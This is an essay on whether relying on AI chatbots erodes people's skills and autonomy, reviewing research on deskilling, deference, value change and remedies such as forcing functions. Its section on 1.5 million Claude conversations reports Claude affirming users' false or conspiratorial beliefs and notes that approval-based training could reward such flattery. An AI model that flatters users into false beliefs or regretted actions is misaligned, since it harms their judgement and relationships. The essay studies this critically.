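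People can lose agency without losing any skill. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, describe NarxCare, a system that predicts whether a patient asking for opioid painkillers may be addicted. Doctors who prescribe more than it advises risk losing their licence and even being prosecuted. A doctor may therefore know what her patient needs and still not dare to prescribe it.

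Most of the evidence that Bengio and colleagues cite is about competence, including the fall in doctors' detection rates in the Polish colonoscopy study. They also cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week may be unusually attached to it, but attachment isn't the same as losing self-control. They acknowledge major gaps in the evidence, partly because researchers have little access to real conversations and don't agree on what autonomy means when people use AI. For example, Akgun and Toker measured "cognitive autonomy" by asking students how they worked with an AI's draft, which is very different from measuring how many adenomas a doctor finds. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) adds that existing studies measure effects at single points in time rather than how they build up.

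### From lost skill to lost autonomy

The argument that deskilling costs people their autonomy has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who regularly hand a task to AI lose the skill of doing it, or never gain it.
2. They need that skill to form their own judgements or to act on them.
3. Having the AI available does not make up for the missing skill.
4. Therefore, people who regularly hand the task to AI become less autonomous.

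The conclusion holds for any task where all three premises are true. Experiments can test the first premise. They suggest that learners often gain less when AI gives them finished answers, but results are mixed on whether experienced doctors lose skill.

People can lose many skills without losing autonomy. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite positioning. She still knows where she is and can go where she wants. Sharma and colleagues hold that losing a skill disempowers someone only if she needs it to see the world accurately, to judge by her own values or to act on them. Buijsman and colleagues similarly see little harm in a programmer becoming worse at coding alone if he produces better programs with AI. They argue that people often give up autonomy in one task to gain more control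 over their larger goals. Buijsman and colleagues worry much more about people losing the ability to make decisions.

Whether someone needs a skill also depends on her circumstances and on what she cares about. A sailor needs to navigate by the stars again if her satellite receiver fails. If she goes to sea because she loves finding her own way, relying on the receiver takes away something she values even while it works. The furniture manager probably needs some skill at strategy, because without it she can't tell which plans would protect her workers' jobs. She may need only enough skill to recognise a bad plan, even if she couldn't write one herself.

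Researchers disagree more deeply about whether autonomy depends on what happens to people or on what they are able to do. Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by outcomes. Suppose the manager follows every plan without reading it, and by luck every plan is sound and fits her values. She is not disempowered by their definition, because her beliefs are accurate and her actions serve her goals. Bengio and colleagues define autonomy as a capacity for self-rule, which she seems to lack, since she would have followed a plan that conflicted with her values just as readily. Their definition allows an earlier warning, which matters because she can't know in advance that the next plan will suit her as well as the last.

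### Is the chatbot part of her mind?

The third premise assumes that what a person can do only with AI is not fully her own ability. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers challenged this kind of assumption in "The Extended Mind" (1998), with a thought experiment that *Shedding Light on the Extended Mind* retells. Otto and Inga both want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, whose memory is impaired, looks up the address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto already believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it. *Embodying Bounded Rationality* explains that, in Clark's view, a resource is part of someone's thinking because of what it does, wherever it is.

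Clark extends the idea to AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), arguing that it is people's "basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems". If so, testing the manager without her chatbot is like testing Otto without his notebook, and a low score doesn't show that she has lost anything. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* describes a rival view, embedded cognition, whose supporters accept that people think with the help of tools but deny that the tools are literally parts of the mind.

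Even by Clark and Chalmers's own criteria, a chatbot differs from the notebook. Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts its entries automatically. He also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether this last condition was essential. A chatbot can meet the first three conditions, although automatic trust is close to what Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender. But the manager's case does not meet the fourth, because she was not looking up a conclusion she had already reached, as Otto does. She had never considered moving upmarket until the chatbot proposed it.

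Counting the chatbot as part of her mind would not protect her autonomy. Otto thinks with his notebook, so someone who secretly rewrote it would gain control of his beliefs. *Supporting Human Autonomy in AI Systems* argues that algorithms represent the interests of third parties, so people are wrong to see them as impartial extensions of themselves. The paper's case study is a video recommender, whose owner may profit from keeping people watching. A chatbot company may have no interest in where furniture makers open showrooms, but it still decides how its model answers. Clark himself places the living person at the centre of the extended mind. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes him as writing that the organism "remains the core and currently the most active element", which hardly describes someone who adopts plans without reading them.

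Depending on an AI provider may reduce a person's freedom even if the provider behaves well. The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person is unfree whenever someone else could interfere with her choices at will, as a slave is unfree even under a kind master. An AI company has a much weaker power of this kind over customers who can't manage without its model, since it can change the model, raise the price or withdraw the service. A customer can protect herself from any one company by switching to a rival or by running a freely available model on her own computer. She would still depend on some AI, but people also depend on electricity companies without feeling much less free, partly because regulators limit what those companies can do.

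### Trusting experts

Everyone has to defer to people who know more. A patient who can't read her own scan doesn't lose autonomy by following her doctor's advice, and she may gain some if the treatment gives her more years to do what she cares about. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference is often appropriate, as when children follow their parents' guidance. They see a problem only when deferring gives people false beliefs or leads them to judge or act against their own values.

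But the patient usually has ways to judge her doctor. She can check that he has a licence, ask for a second opinion and complain to a regulator. A chatbot user has fewer ways to tell when to be suspicious. Buijsman and colleagues note that most tools give some sign that they are failing. A broken shovel looks and feels wrong, and radiologists learn to notice when a patient's breathing has spoiled a scan. AI systems mostly give no such sign, so people have to go by general claims about the system's accuracy. They then rely on it too much in some cases and too little in others.

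Someone who has lost the relevant skill is even worse placed, because she may miss errors that an expert would see. This matters particularly for people whose job is to supervise AI. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) criticises laws such as the European Union's AI Act for requiring a human overseer without specifying the conditions of that person's competence. This is a little unfair, because the Act does tell organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence and training, but it doesn't require anyone to test whether overseers could still do the work unaided.

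Deferring about values is also harder to defend than deferring about facts. The philosopher Alison Hills argues that someone who takes a friend's word that eating meat is wrong may know that it is wrong without understanding why. She would then struggle to work out whether wearing leather shoes is wrong too. The manager can reasonably ask a chatbot how many jobs a plan would eliminate, but if she asks whether jobs matter more than profit and adopts the answer, she has let the chatbot choose her goal.

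Another difference is that there are many doctors but only a few widely used AI models. Suppose two doctors each misdiagnose 10% of patients, and their mistakes are independent. They will both be wrong about the same patient only 1% of the time, so a second opinion is worth having. If both take their diagnoses from the same AI, and it is wrong 10% of the time, they will both be wrong 10% of the time, and the second opinion won't reveal the mistake. When millions of people rely on the same AI, each of them therefore loses some of their ability to check its answers by asking someone else.

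Relying on AI may also leave people with less to choose from. Hertie School's *The threat to human autonomy in AI systems is a design problem* argues that if AI makes cultural products more alike, people will find it harder to exercise autonomy in choosing between them. The experiments on homogenisation support this only indirectly, because they measured short stories and lists of ideas rather than the range of books, careers or ways of life open to people.

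### Values that change unnoticed

AI could also reduce autonomy without affecting any skill, by changing what people want. Many philosophers have judged authenticity by whether a person endorses her motives now. Buijsman and colleagues think this misses cases where an outside influence produced the endorsement. They propose that authenticity requires, at a minimum, that she could in principle become aware that her values have shifted. Otherwise she can't ask whether the change fits who she is.

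In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, a biased writing assistant moved people's opinions about social media. Only 10% of participants noticed the bias when the assistant's suggestions supported their views, and only 30% when the suggestions opposed them. In another experiment, by Vicente and Matute, people classified medical images with help from a biased AI. They made more errors of the kind the AI made than people who had no AI, and they continued to do so on a second task without it.

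These findings do not show that chatbots change people's values. The second experiment measured mistakes about images and included only one unaided task. Opinions about social media are closer to values, but the assistant was designed to be one-sided.

The condition is also hard to apply. People constantly absorb values from parents, friends and novels without noticing, and someone who has grown kinder by living among kind people has not become inauthentic. Buijsman and colleagues can reply that she could notice the change if she thought about it, but perhaps most of the people who used the biased assistant could too. The condition therefore has to specify how hard a change must be to notice before it stops being the person's own.

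If relying on AI does change people's values, the change may be harder to reverse than a loss of skill. Buijsman and colleagues point out that taking the AI away can sometimes be enough to restore a skill. Someone whose values have changed may see no reason to change them back. Buijsman and colleagues also warn that people outside the West may be especially at risk, because ChatGPT's answers tend to reflect American norms.

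### Skills that belong to a good life

Some skills may be worth keeping even if an AI could always exercise them for us. In "Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age" (2015), the philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that people become patient, fair or compassionate through repeated practice in situations that demand it. If machines handle those situations instead, people may lose that practice. One of her examples is robots that care for the sick and elderly, which could spare families a heavy burden but also take away chances to learn how to care. She does not think this loss is inevitable, since technology could also help people develop moral skills.

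The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah makes a similar distinction in "The Age of De-Skilling" (2025), an essay for The Atlantic. He thinks it is reasonable to lose many skills in exchange for better tools, but not capacities such as judgement, imagination and empathy, which he considers part of being human.

Losing a skill does not always reduce a person's autonomy. Someone might freely decide not to learn to comfort people, and we could think her life poorer without thinking her less in charge of it. But noticing that a colleague feels humiliated, or that a profitable plan is cruel, is part of seeing a situation accurately and judging it by one's own values. Losing these skills would therefore reduce autonomy in a way that forgetting how to navigate by the stars would not. There is little evidence so far about whether using AI weakens them, because studies of lost skill have tested people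 on tasks such as finding polyps and solving fractions.

### What 1.5 million conversations show

Sharma and colleagues, who include researchers at Anthropic, also looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, during one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they used Claude models to read them. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of "disempowerment potential". A user might come to hold false beliefs, for instance because Claude agreed that the government was plotting against him, might leave moral judgements to Claude, or might hand over decisions and actions that involve his values.

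Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common of the three, at 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1,140 of the 1.5 million. Each of the other two occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. The potential was more common in conversations about personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with about 5% of those about health and under 1% of those about software. These percentages include moderate cases, so they can't be compared directly with the 0.076%.

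The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. On a four-level scale, that is accurate enough to show broad patterns but not to count rare cases exactly. If the model rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, two-thirds of the reported figure. In the other direction, the filter wrongly discarded roughly a tenth of the conversations that should have gone through. Sharma and colleagues say their results are not precise estimates.

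More importantly, an interaction can have the potential to reduce someone's autonomy without actually reducing it. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a patient's relationship with her doctor. He controls her access to medicines and much of what she knows about her health, so he could easily override her wishes, but a good doctor doesn't. Asking Claude to write a break-up message carries a similar potential, but a transcript seldom shows what the user valued or whether the message reflected it. He may have decided weeks earlier and wanted help only with the wording.

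Some transcripts did contain signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators as a result. In 0.018%, or about 270 conversations, users showed signs of having acted against their own values, often by expressing regret about sending a message that Claude had drafted. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so. But people also regret messages they wrote themselves, and without knowing how often, one can't tell whether Claude made regret more likely.

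In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of approving ratings than average. The share was also above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they didn't know the beliefs were false. It was well below average where there were signs that users regretted their actions. A company that trains its AI to win approval could therefore encourage disempowerment without intending to. But Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic uses to represent human preferences in training. On 360 artificial prompts, choosing the answers the model rated highest did not much change how often replies were disempowering. Users' approval may also reflect a considered wish to leave some decisions to others.

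In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential to reduce the user's autonomy became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 shortly before that rise, but the increase continued over several months, so the releases can't fully explain it. A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

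The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential could rise solely because of a change in who leaves ratings. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 rated conversations, or 2%, have this potential. A better model then makes fewer mistakes, so 400 users who would have complained don't leave a rating. The same 20 conversations are now 3.3% of the remaining 600, although nobody has become more dependent on AI.

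### A message to a sister

Suppose a man has quarrelled with his sister over who should look after their mother. He tells a chatbot his side, asks it for a message and sends it unchanged. Sharma and colleagues found many users doing something similar. They also cite an experiment in which people who discussed a real conflict with a flattering AI became less willing to repair the relationship.

If he barely reads the message and later feels, as one of Claude's users put it, that "it wasn't me", most accounts agree that something has gone wrong. He neither understood nor accepted what he sent, and it didn't express what he cared about. The accounts differ when he sincerely agrees with every line:

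| Account | He held these views before he asked | The chatbot has turned him against his sister |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | No loss, and perhaps more agency if he struggles with words | Unclear, since nobody set out to manipulate him |
| Sharma and colleagues | No loss | A loss if his new view of her is false or goes against his deeper values |
| Extended mind | The message is his own | The message may still be his own, if he always thinks with the chatbot |
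| Buijsman and colleagues | No loss | A loss if he could not have noticed the change |
| Vallor | He misses practice at making peace | He misses the practice and may also be less inclined to make peace |

It isn't clear that he is the author of the message. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) proposes a category between creating something intentionally and having a tool extend one's thinking. The message would then be partly his, which seems right if he chose its purpose and the chatbot chose its words. Someone who sends a printed greeting card similarly chooses its purpose but doesn't write the words.

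More data could settle some of these disagreements. For example, an interview might reveal what he thought of his sister beforehand and whether he noticed his opinion changing. But suppose he sends every difficult message this way for ten years, each one says what he means, and he and his sister stay close. He has then lost nothing by Sharma and colleagues' definition, while on Vallor's view he may have become unable to apologise.

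## Which ways of using AI avoid these losses?

Before asking the chatbot for a strategy, the furniture manager could have spent ten minutes writing her own. She could then have compared the two and might have noticed that the chatbot's plan ignored what her customers buy. Her draft would also have recorded ideas that she might not have recalled after reading the chatbot's plan. But writing it would have required the effort that she went to the chatbot to avoid.

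There is little evidence so far that thinking before consulting AI protects people's range of ideas. In the experiment by Qin and colleagues, people who wrote some ideas before opening GPT-4 produced ideas that overlapped less with GPT-4's but weren't clearly more varied. Researchers know more about whether thinking first helps people catch wrong answers, mainly from tests of software that delays or hides the AI's suggestion.

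### Making people think first

Designers call this kind of feature a cognitive forcing function. It interrupts people as they make a decision, much as checklists and diagnostic time-outs do in hospitals, so that they don't just accept the first answer they see. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions in an experiment with 199 online workers. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for one that had fewer but tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested swaps and gave reasons for them, but in a quarter of the pictures it missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrates.

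One version showed the suggestion only if people clicked a button. Another made them answer first, then let them change their answer after seeing the AI's. The third made them wait 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image. For comparison, some people saw the suggestion immediately and others had no AI:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
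| Right ingredient removed, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient removed | n/a | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, showing its suggestion immediately lowered people's accuracy by 41 percentage points. The forcing functions reduced that loss by 19 points, but people still followed about half of the wrong suggestions. The three versions did not clearly differ in effect, so the experiment provides no evidence that answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

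Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The clearest difference was in perceived complexity, which people rated at 2.95 out of 5 for the forcing functions, compared with 2.64. People also trusted the forcing functions slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them often, but chance could explain both differences. People who trusted or liked the system more did worse when it was wrong.

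The researchers also conclude that forcing functions help people more if they enjoy effortful thought. This was true of choosing the best possible swap, which hardly anyone managed when the AI was wrong. But both groups improved by nearly the same amount at spotting the right ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% for people who enjoy effortful thought and from 9% to 26% for the others.

Forcing functions can also fail altogether. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who dislike effortful thought.

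### When the AI writes text

*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) tested forcing functions on writing. In the study, 34 employees of a large company answered staff questions on topics such as parental leave and travel, using an official document and an AI-suggested reply. In four of the eight tasks, the document did not support the suggested reply. Each participant had one forcing function, active in half of the tasks. It either made them write their own reply first, made them read the document first, or highlighted the passages closest to the AI's reply.

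Replies scored 5.8 on a six-question checklist when the AI's suggestion was sound and 4.3 when it was false, and the forcing functions did not clearly reduce this gap. But there was little over-reliance for them to prevent, because participants used text from only 13% of the false suggestions, compared with 92% of the sound ones. The false suggestions also always appeared on the same four questions, which may have been harder.

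Some people kept a false AI suggestion and added the correct answer to it. One person told an employee that he could use his company credit card for a hotel on a private trip, then told him to book with his personal card. In the meal experiment, people had to choose between their own answer and the AI's, but a writer can keep both. Drafting an answer first therefore doesn't ensure that she will reject a bad suggestion later.

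Some participants disliked having to write first. One said, "It's always easier to edit someone's work than to start from scratch." Ashktorab and colleagues suspect that people who had to write their own reply in some tasks compensated by relying on the AI more in the others, but their evidence for this is weak.

Software can ask people questions about the AI's answer instead of delaying it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks. Each task came with a plan and a draft by an AI, and the researchers planted an error in three of the plans. One group had to say what assumptions lay behind a step in the plan. Another had to say what would happen if the plan's most important step failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth answered neither.

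People who looked for assumptions missed fewer errors than people who asked "what if", but not clearly fewer than people who were given no questions. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that looking for assumptions reduces over-reliance. In their second analysis, which allows for differences between participants and tasks, people who looked for assumptions appeared less accurate than those given no questions. But that analysis also makes the tasks with planted errors look easier, when they were harder. Both results would make sense if the analysis had accidentally counted right answers as wrong, in which case it would support the paper's conclusion. Until someone checks this, the experiment doesn't show whether either question helps.

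### Hints and questions

Hints mainly help prevent a failure to learn, because the learner still has to do the work. The best evidence for them comes from the guided tutor in the Turkish school, whose pupils did as well in an unaided exam as those who had only a textbook. Tankelevitch and colleagues describe a broader version called process-oriented support, in which an AI helps with difficulties along the way and the person reaches the solution herself. They cite research suggesting that it suits people who are new to a task, have a complex or creative decision to make, or want to learn. A plain answer may be better for someone doing a routine job she already understands.

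Questions might help with fixation and homogenisation too, because the user still has to come up with the ideas. But researchers have rarely used AI to prompt people's own ideas. *A Review of LLM-Assisted Ideation* (2025) covers 61 studies of language models as a source of ideas. The model produced all the ideas in 46 of them, and only four used the model's ideas mainly to stimulate the user's own.

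Holding back part of an answer can make it harder to check. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which people accepted fewer wrong answers when shown a partial solution than when shown no explanation, and fewer still when shown the complete solution. It also cites five experiments, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. An accountant who has to catch the AI's mistakes therefore needs its full working, even though a pupil may need only a hint.

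Hints don't always protect unaided performance, either. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, strategies and guidance clearly left people doing worse alone just afterwards, while ready answers had no such clear effect.

### Asking for more variety

The simplest remedy for homogenisation is to word the request differently. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, using a plain request and five rewordings chosen in advance. In one, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. In another, they told it to consider what most language models would write and then do something different.

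They measured variety partly by effective rank, which uses the same formula as the effective number of ideas. Here, however, *p* is the share of the total spread of the embeddings that lies in one direction, rather than the share of people who have one idea. The result is roughly the number of independent ways in which the answers differ. Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model read the answers and sort them by their main idea:

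| | Plain request | Poet |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, answers from one model | 17.4 | 28.9 |
| Effective rank, answers from all 15 models | 43.7 | 120.2 |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Effective rank rose with all five rewordings. Longer answers can't explain this, because the rewording with the biggest gain produced the shortest answers. The number of ideas also rose slightly, but chance could easily explain that. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the language model could classify. However, the model could not classify 39 to 45% of the answers to reworded prompts, compared with 20% of the others. The rewordings made the answers more varied, but it's unclear how much of the extra variety was in ideas rather than wording. Schaeffer and colleagues did not establish whether the metaphors were good.

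Asking a model to answer as many different people, each with their own persona, may do more to vary the ideas themselves. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares sets of 830 ideas. With ordinary instructions, a model produced ideas in 23 categories and 85 distinct combinations. With personas, it produced 27 categories and 190 combinations, almost as many as the 28 and 196 from people. Also asking the model to revise its ideas step by step raised the number of combinations to 203, but this gain may be due to chance.

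Varied AI output helps a group only if its members' own work becomes more varied. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) tested this by extending Doshi and Hauser's story experiment, giving writers plot ideas from a range of AI personas. It concludes that the original loss of variety came from the narrowness of the AI's ideas rather than from working with AI. This supports varying the AI's output, but the writers had its plot ideas to draw on, so the experiment doesn't show that their stories would differ more without the AI.

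The remedy also requires someone to give different users different personas. A manager acting alone can ask a chatbot for an unusual strategy, but her rivals may make the same request, and Parikh found that models often share their second choice as well as their first. Asking for ten strategies and picking one herself might help more, especially if she uses what she knows about her customers.

### Working without AI

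Experts probably have to keep using a skill to retain it. Employers could schedule days without AI, but the evidence that this preserves skill is mixed. The Polish colonoscopy doctors worked without AI on some days, and their unaided detection rate still fell, while there was no decline at a Japanese hospital with a similar arrangement.

Unaided days can also harm the people the expert serves. If AI helps other doctors as much as it helped the experienced doctors in the Danish trial, they would miss adenomas in about one extra patient in eight on each unaided day. Doctors could avoid this by practising on recorded examinations. Regular tests on such recordings would also show whether their skill was fading, provided they took the first test before they started using AI.

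*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing whether people notice an AI's mistakes. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly plants errors in the AI's output and sees who rejects them, much as companies test their staff with fake scam emails. For example, if doctors use an AI to draft replies to patients, an investigator could put wrong medical advice into one draft, and would have to be ready to stop the email if the doctor tried to send it.

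People who fail a drill would first get only a warning, then training if they kept failing. If many staff failed, the organisation might have to add safeguards or stop using the AI. Hunter and colleagues warn that drills could make staff anxious, teach them to reject good advice, or drive them to chatbots that their employer doesn't monitor. They also rule out live drills where a mistake could be catastrophic, as in the control of nuclear weapons. They report no trial of the idea, so it is unclear whether drills would make people more careful outside the drills.

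Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following an AI's advice on a problem that one would have solved better alone. A drill can't identify this by itself, because a doctor who misses the planted error might have made the same mistake without AI. In that case, she needs to learn more medicine, and a warning to be vigilant won't help her. To tell whether she relied too much on the AI or lacked the knowledge, her employer would also have to test her on similar cases without AI.

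### Training people to use AI

Training aims to change people's habits, so it could in principle protect them even when the software doesn't. In *Critical Thinking with Generative AI*, Zahra, He and colleagues (2026) report a pilot in which 14 students in a university statistics course learned over a semester to use ChatGPT as a "thinking partner". The students first thought about a problem alone, then discussed it with ChatGPT, then reported how their thinking had changed. They handed in their chat logs, and about five marks per assignment depended on how well they had used the AI.

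By the end, the students rated themselves higher on all ten questions about statistics and AI tools, and on most aspects of understanding and using AI. They did not rate themselves better at resisting persuasion by AI. A standardised test of critical thinking showed no clear change:

| Part of the test | Average percentile before | Average percentile after |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing conclusions | 44 | 37 |
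| Evaluating arguments | 36 | 36 |
| Recognising assumptions | 33 | 37 |

Zahra and colleagues conclude that the course can improve students' learning of statistics, but their only measure of that learning was how confident students felt. Most people would feel more confident after a semester of statistics even without ChatGPT, and the pilot had no comparison group. With fourteen students, it also could detect only a large change in critical thinking.

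The chat logs are more discouraging than the test scores. Zahra and colleagues found that students mostly used ChatGPT to confirm their work rather than discuss it, even though the course taught and rewarded discussion. Of the students' 442 messages, 37% described the assignment, 22% asked for general improvements, and only 12% raised deeper questions. These proportions hardly changed over seven assignments.

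### Which remedies help people when the AI is gone?

Few of these trials tested what people could do afterwards without AI. Several measured the work that people produced with AI's help, or how they felt about it:

| Remedy | Result with AI, or in self-ratings | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing ideas first | Less overlap with the AI | Not tested |
| Forcing functions | Fewer wrong suggestions followed in some experiments | Not tested |
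| Hints and guidance | Much better practice scores with the guided tutor | No loss with the tutor, but a loss in Kumar and colleagues' experiments |
| Varied AI output | More varied AI output, and possibly more varied stories | Not tested |
| "Thinking partner" course | Higher confidence | No clear change in critical thinking |

A forcing function that makes people answer before seeing the AI's suggestion could have a lasting benefit, because they practise the skill every time. After six months, they may be better at working alone than colleagues who see suggestions immediately. Nobody has measured this, but an employer could do so by randomly assigning staff to the two designs, then testing everyone without AI.

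### Who would choose the harder version?

An effective remedy won't help people who avoid using it. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an analysis of more than 100 studies by Louise David and colleagues at Radboud University. The analysis found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. Users who find a chatbot's questions tiresome can usually get a direct answer from another chatbot.

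Companies that judge a design by users' immediate approval may reject the design that best protects those users. Participants in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment found "what if" questions more helpful than questions about assumptions, even though they missed more errors with the "what if" questions. Conversations with Claude that might have disempowered users also received a higher share of approving ratings than average.

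Schools and employers can reward effort in ways that a chatbot company may not. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people rejected twice as many wrong answers when they received payments and immediate feedback. Hunter and colleagues suggest that insurers might charge less to firms that manage over-reliance well. They also note that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to take account of people's tendency to over-rely on them. None of this affects someone asking a chatbot for advice at home, who has to decide for herself that the effort is worthwhile.

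### What friction costs

Sometimes it isn't worthwhile. The meal experiment allows a rough estimate of what forcing functions cost when the AI is right. The AI was right about three-quarters of the meals and wrong about the rest, so one can work out people's accuracy when it was right from the other two figures:

suggestion shown immediately: (56 − 0.25 × 8)/0.75 = 72%

forcing function: (57 − 0.25 × 27)/0.75 = 67%

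The forcing functions therefore added 19 points when the AI was wrong and took away about 5 when it was right. If *a* is the probability that the AI is right, the average effect is:

net change = 19(1 − *a*) − 5*a* = 19 − 24*a*

Forcing functions help if *a*, the share of AI answers that are right, is below about 0.79, and do harm above it. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, they would make people about 4 points less accurate. These figures use rounded averages, and the 5-point loss may be partly or wholly due to chance. People might also treat a more reliable AI differently. But the direction makes sense, because people lose more by resisting better advice. The calculation also leaves out time. Waiting 30 seconds for each of 20 answers takes ten minutes, and in an emergency even one wait could be dangerous.

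Friction can also make people too suspicious. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes "algorithm aversion", in which people ignore accurate recommendations or avoid a system altogether, and so lose its benefits. Badly placed friction has the opposite effect. When Beck and colleagues made workers correct every figure they rejected, the workers missed more of the AI's errors.

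Ashktorab and colleagues suggest forcing people to think only when the AI isn't highly confident. This would save time, but Ibrahim and colleagues note that language models can't yet reliably express how uncertain they are. If the AI were confident but wrong, the system wouldn't prompt the user to think, and she would be more likely to accept the mistake.

People can instead decide when to use AI by considering which skill they might lose. Ibrahim and colleagues worry less about losing speed at mental arithmetic, because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually do little harm. They worry more about losing reasoning, writing and judgement, because language models are less reliable at these and many other tasks depend on these skills. On this view, the furniture manager can safely let a chatbot turn her sales figures into a chart, but she should write down her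 own strategy before reading the chatbot's.
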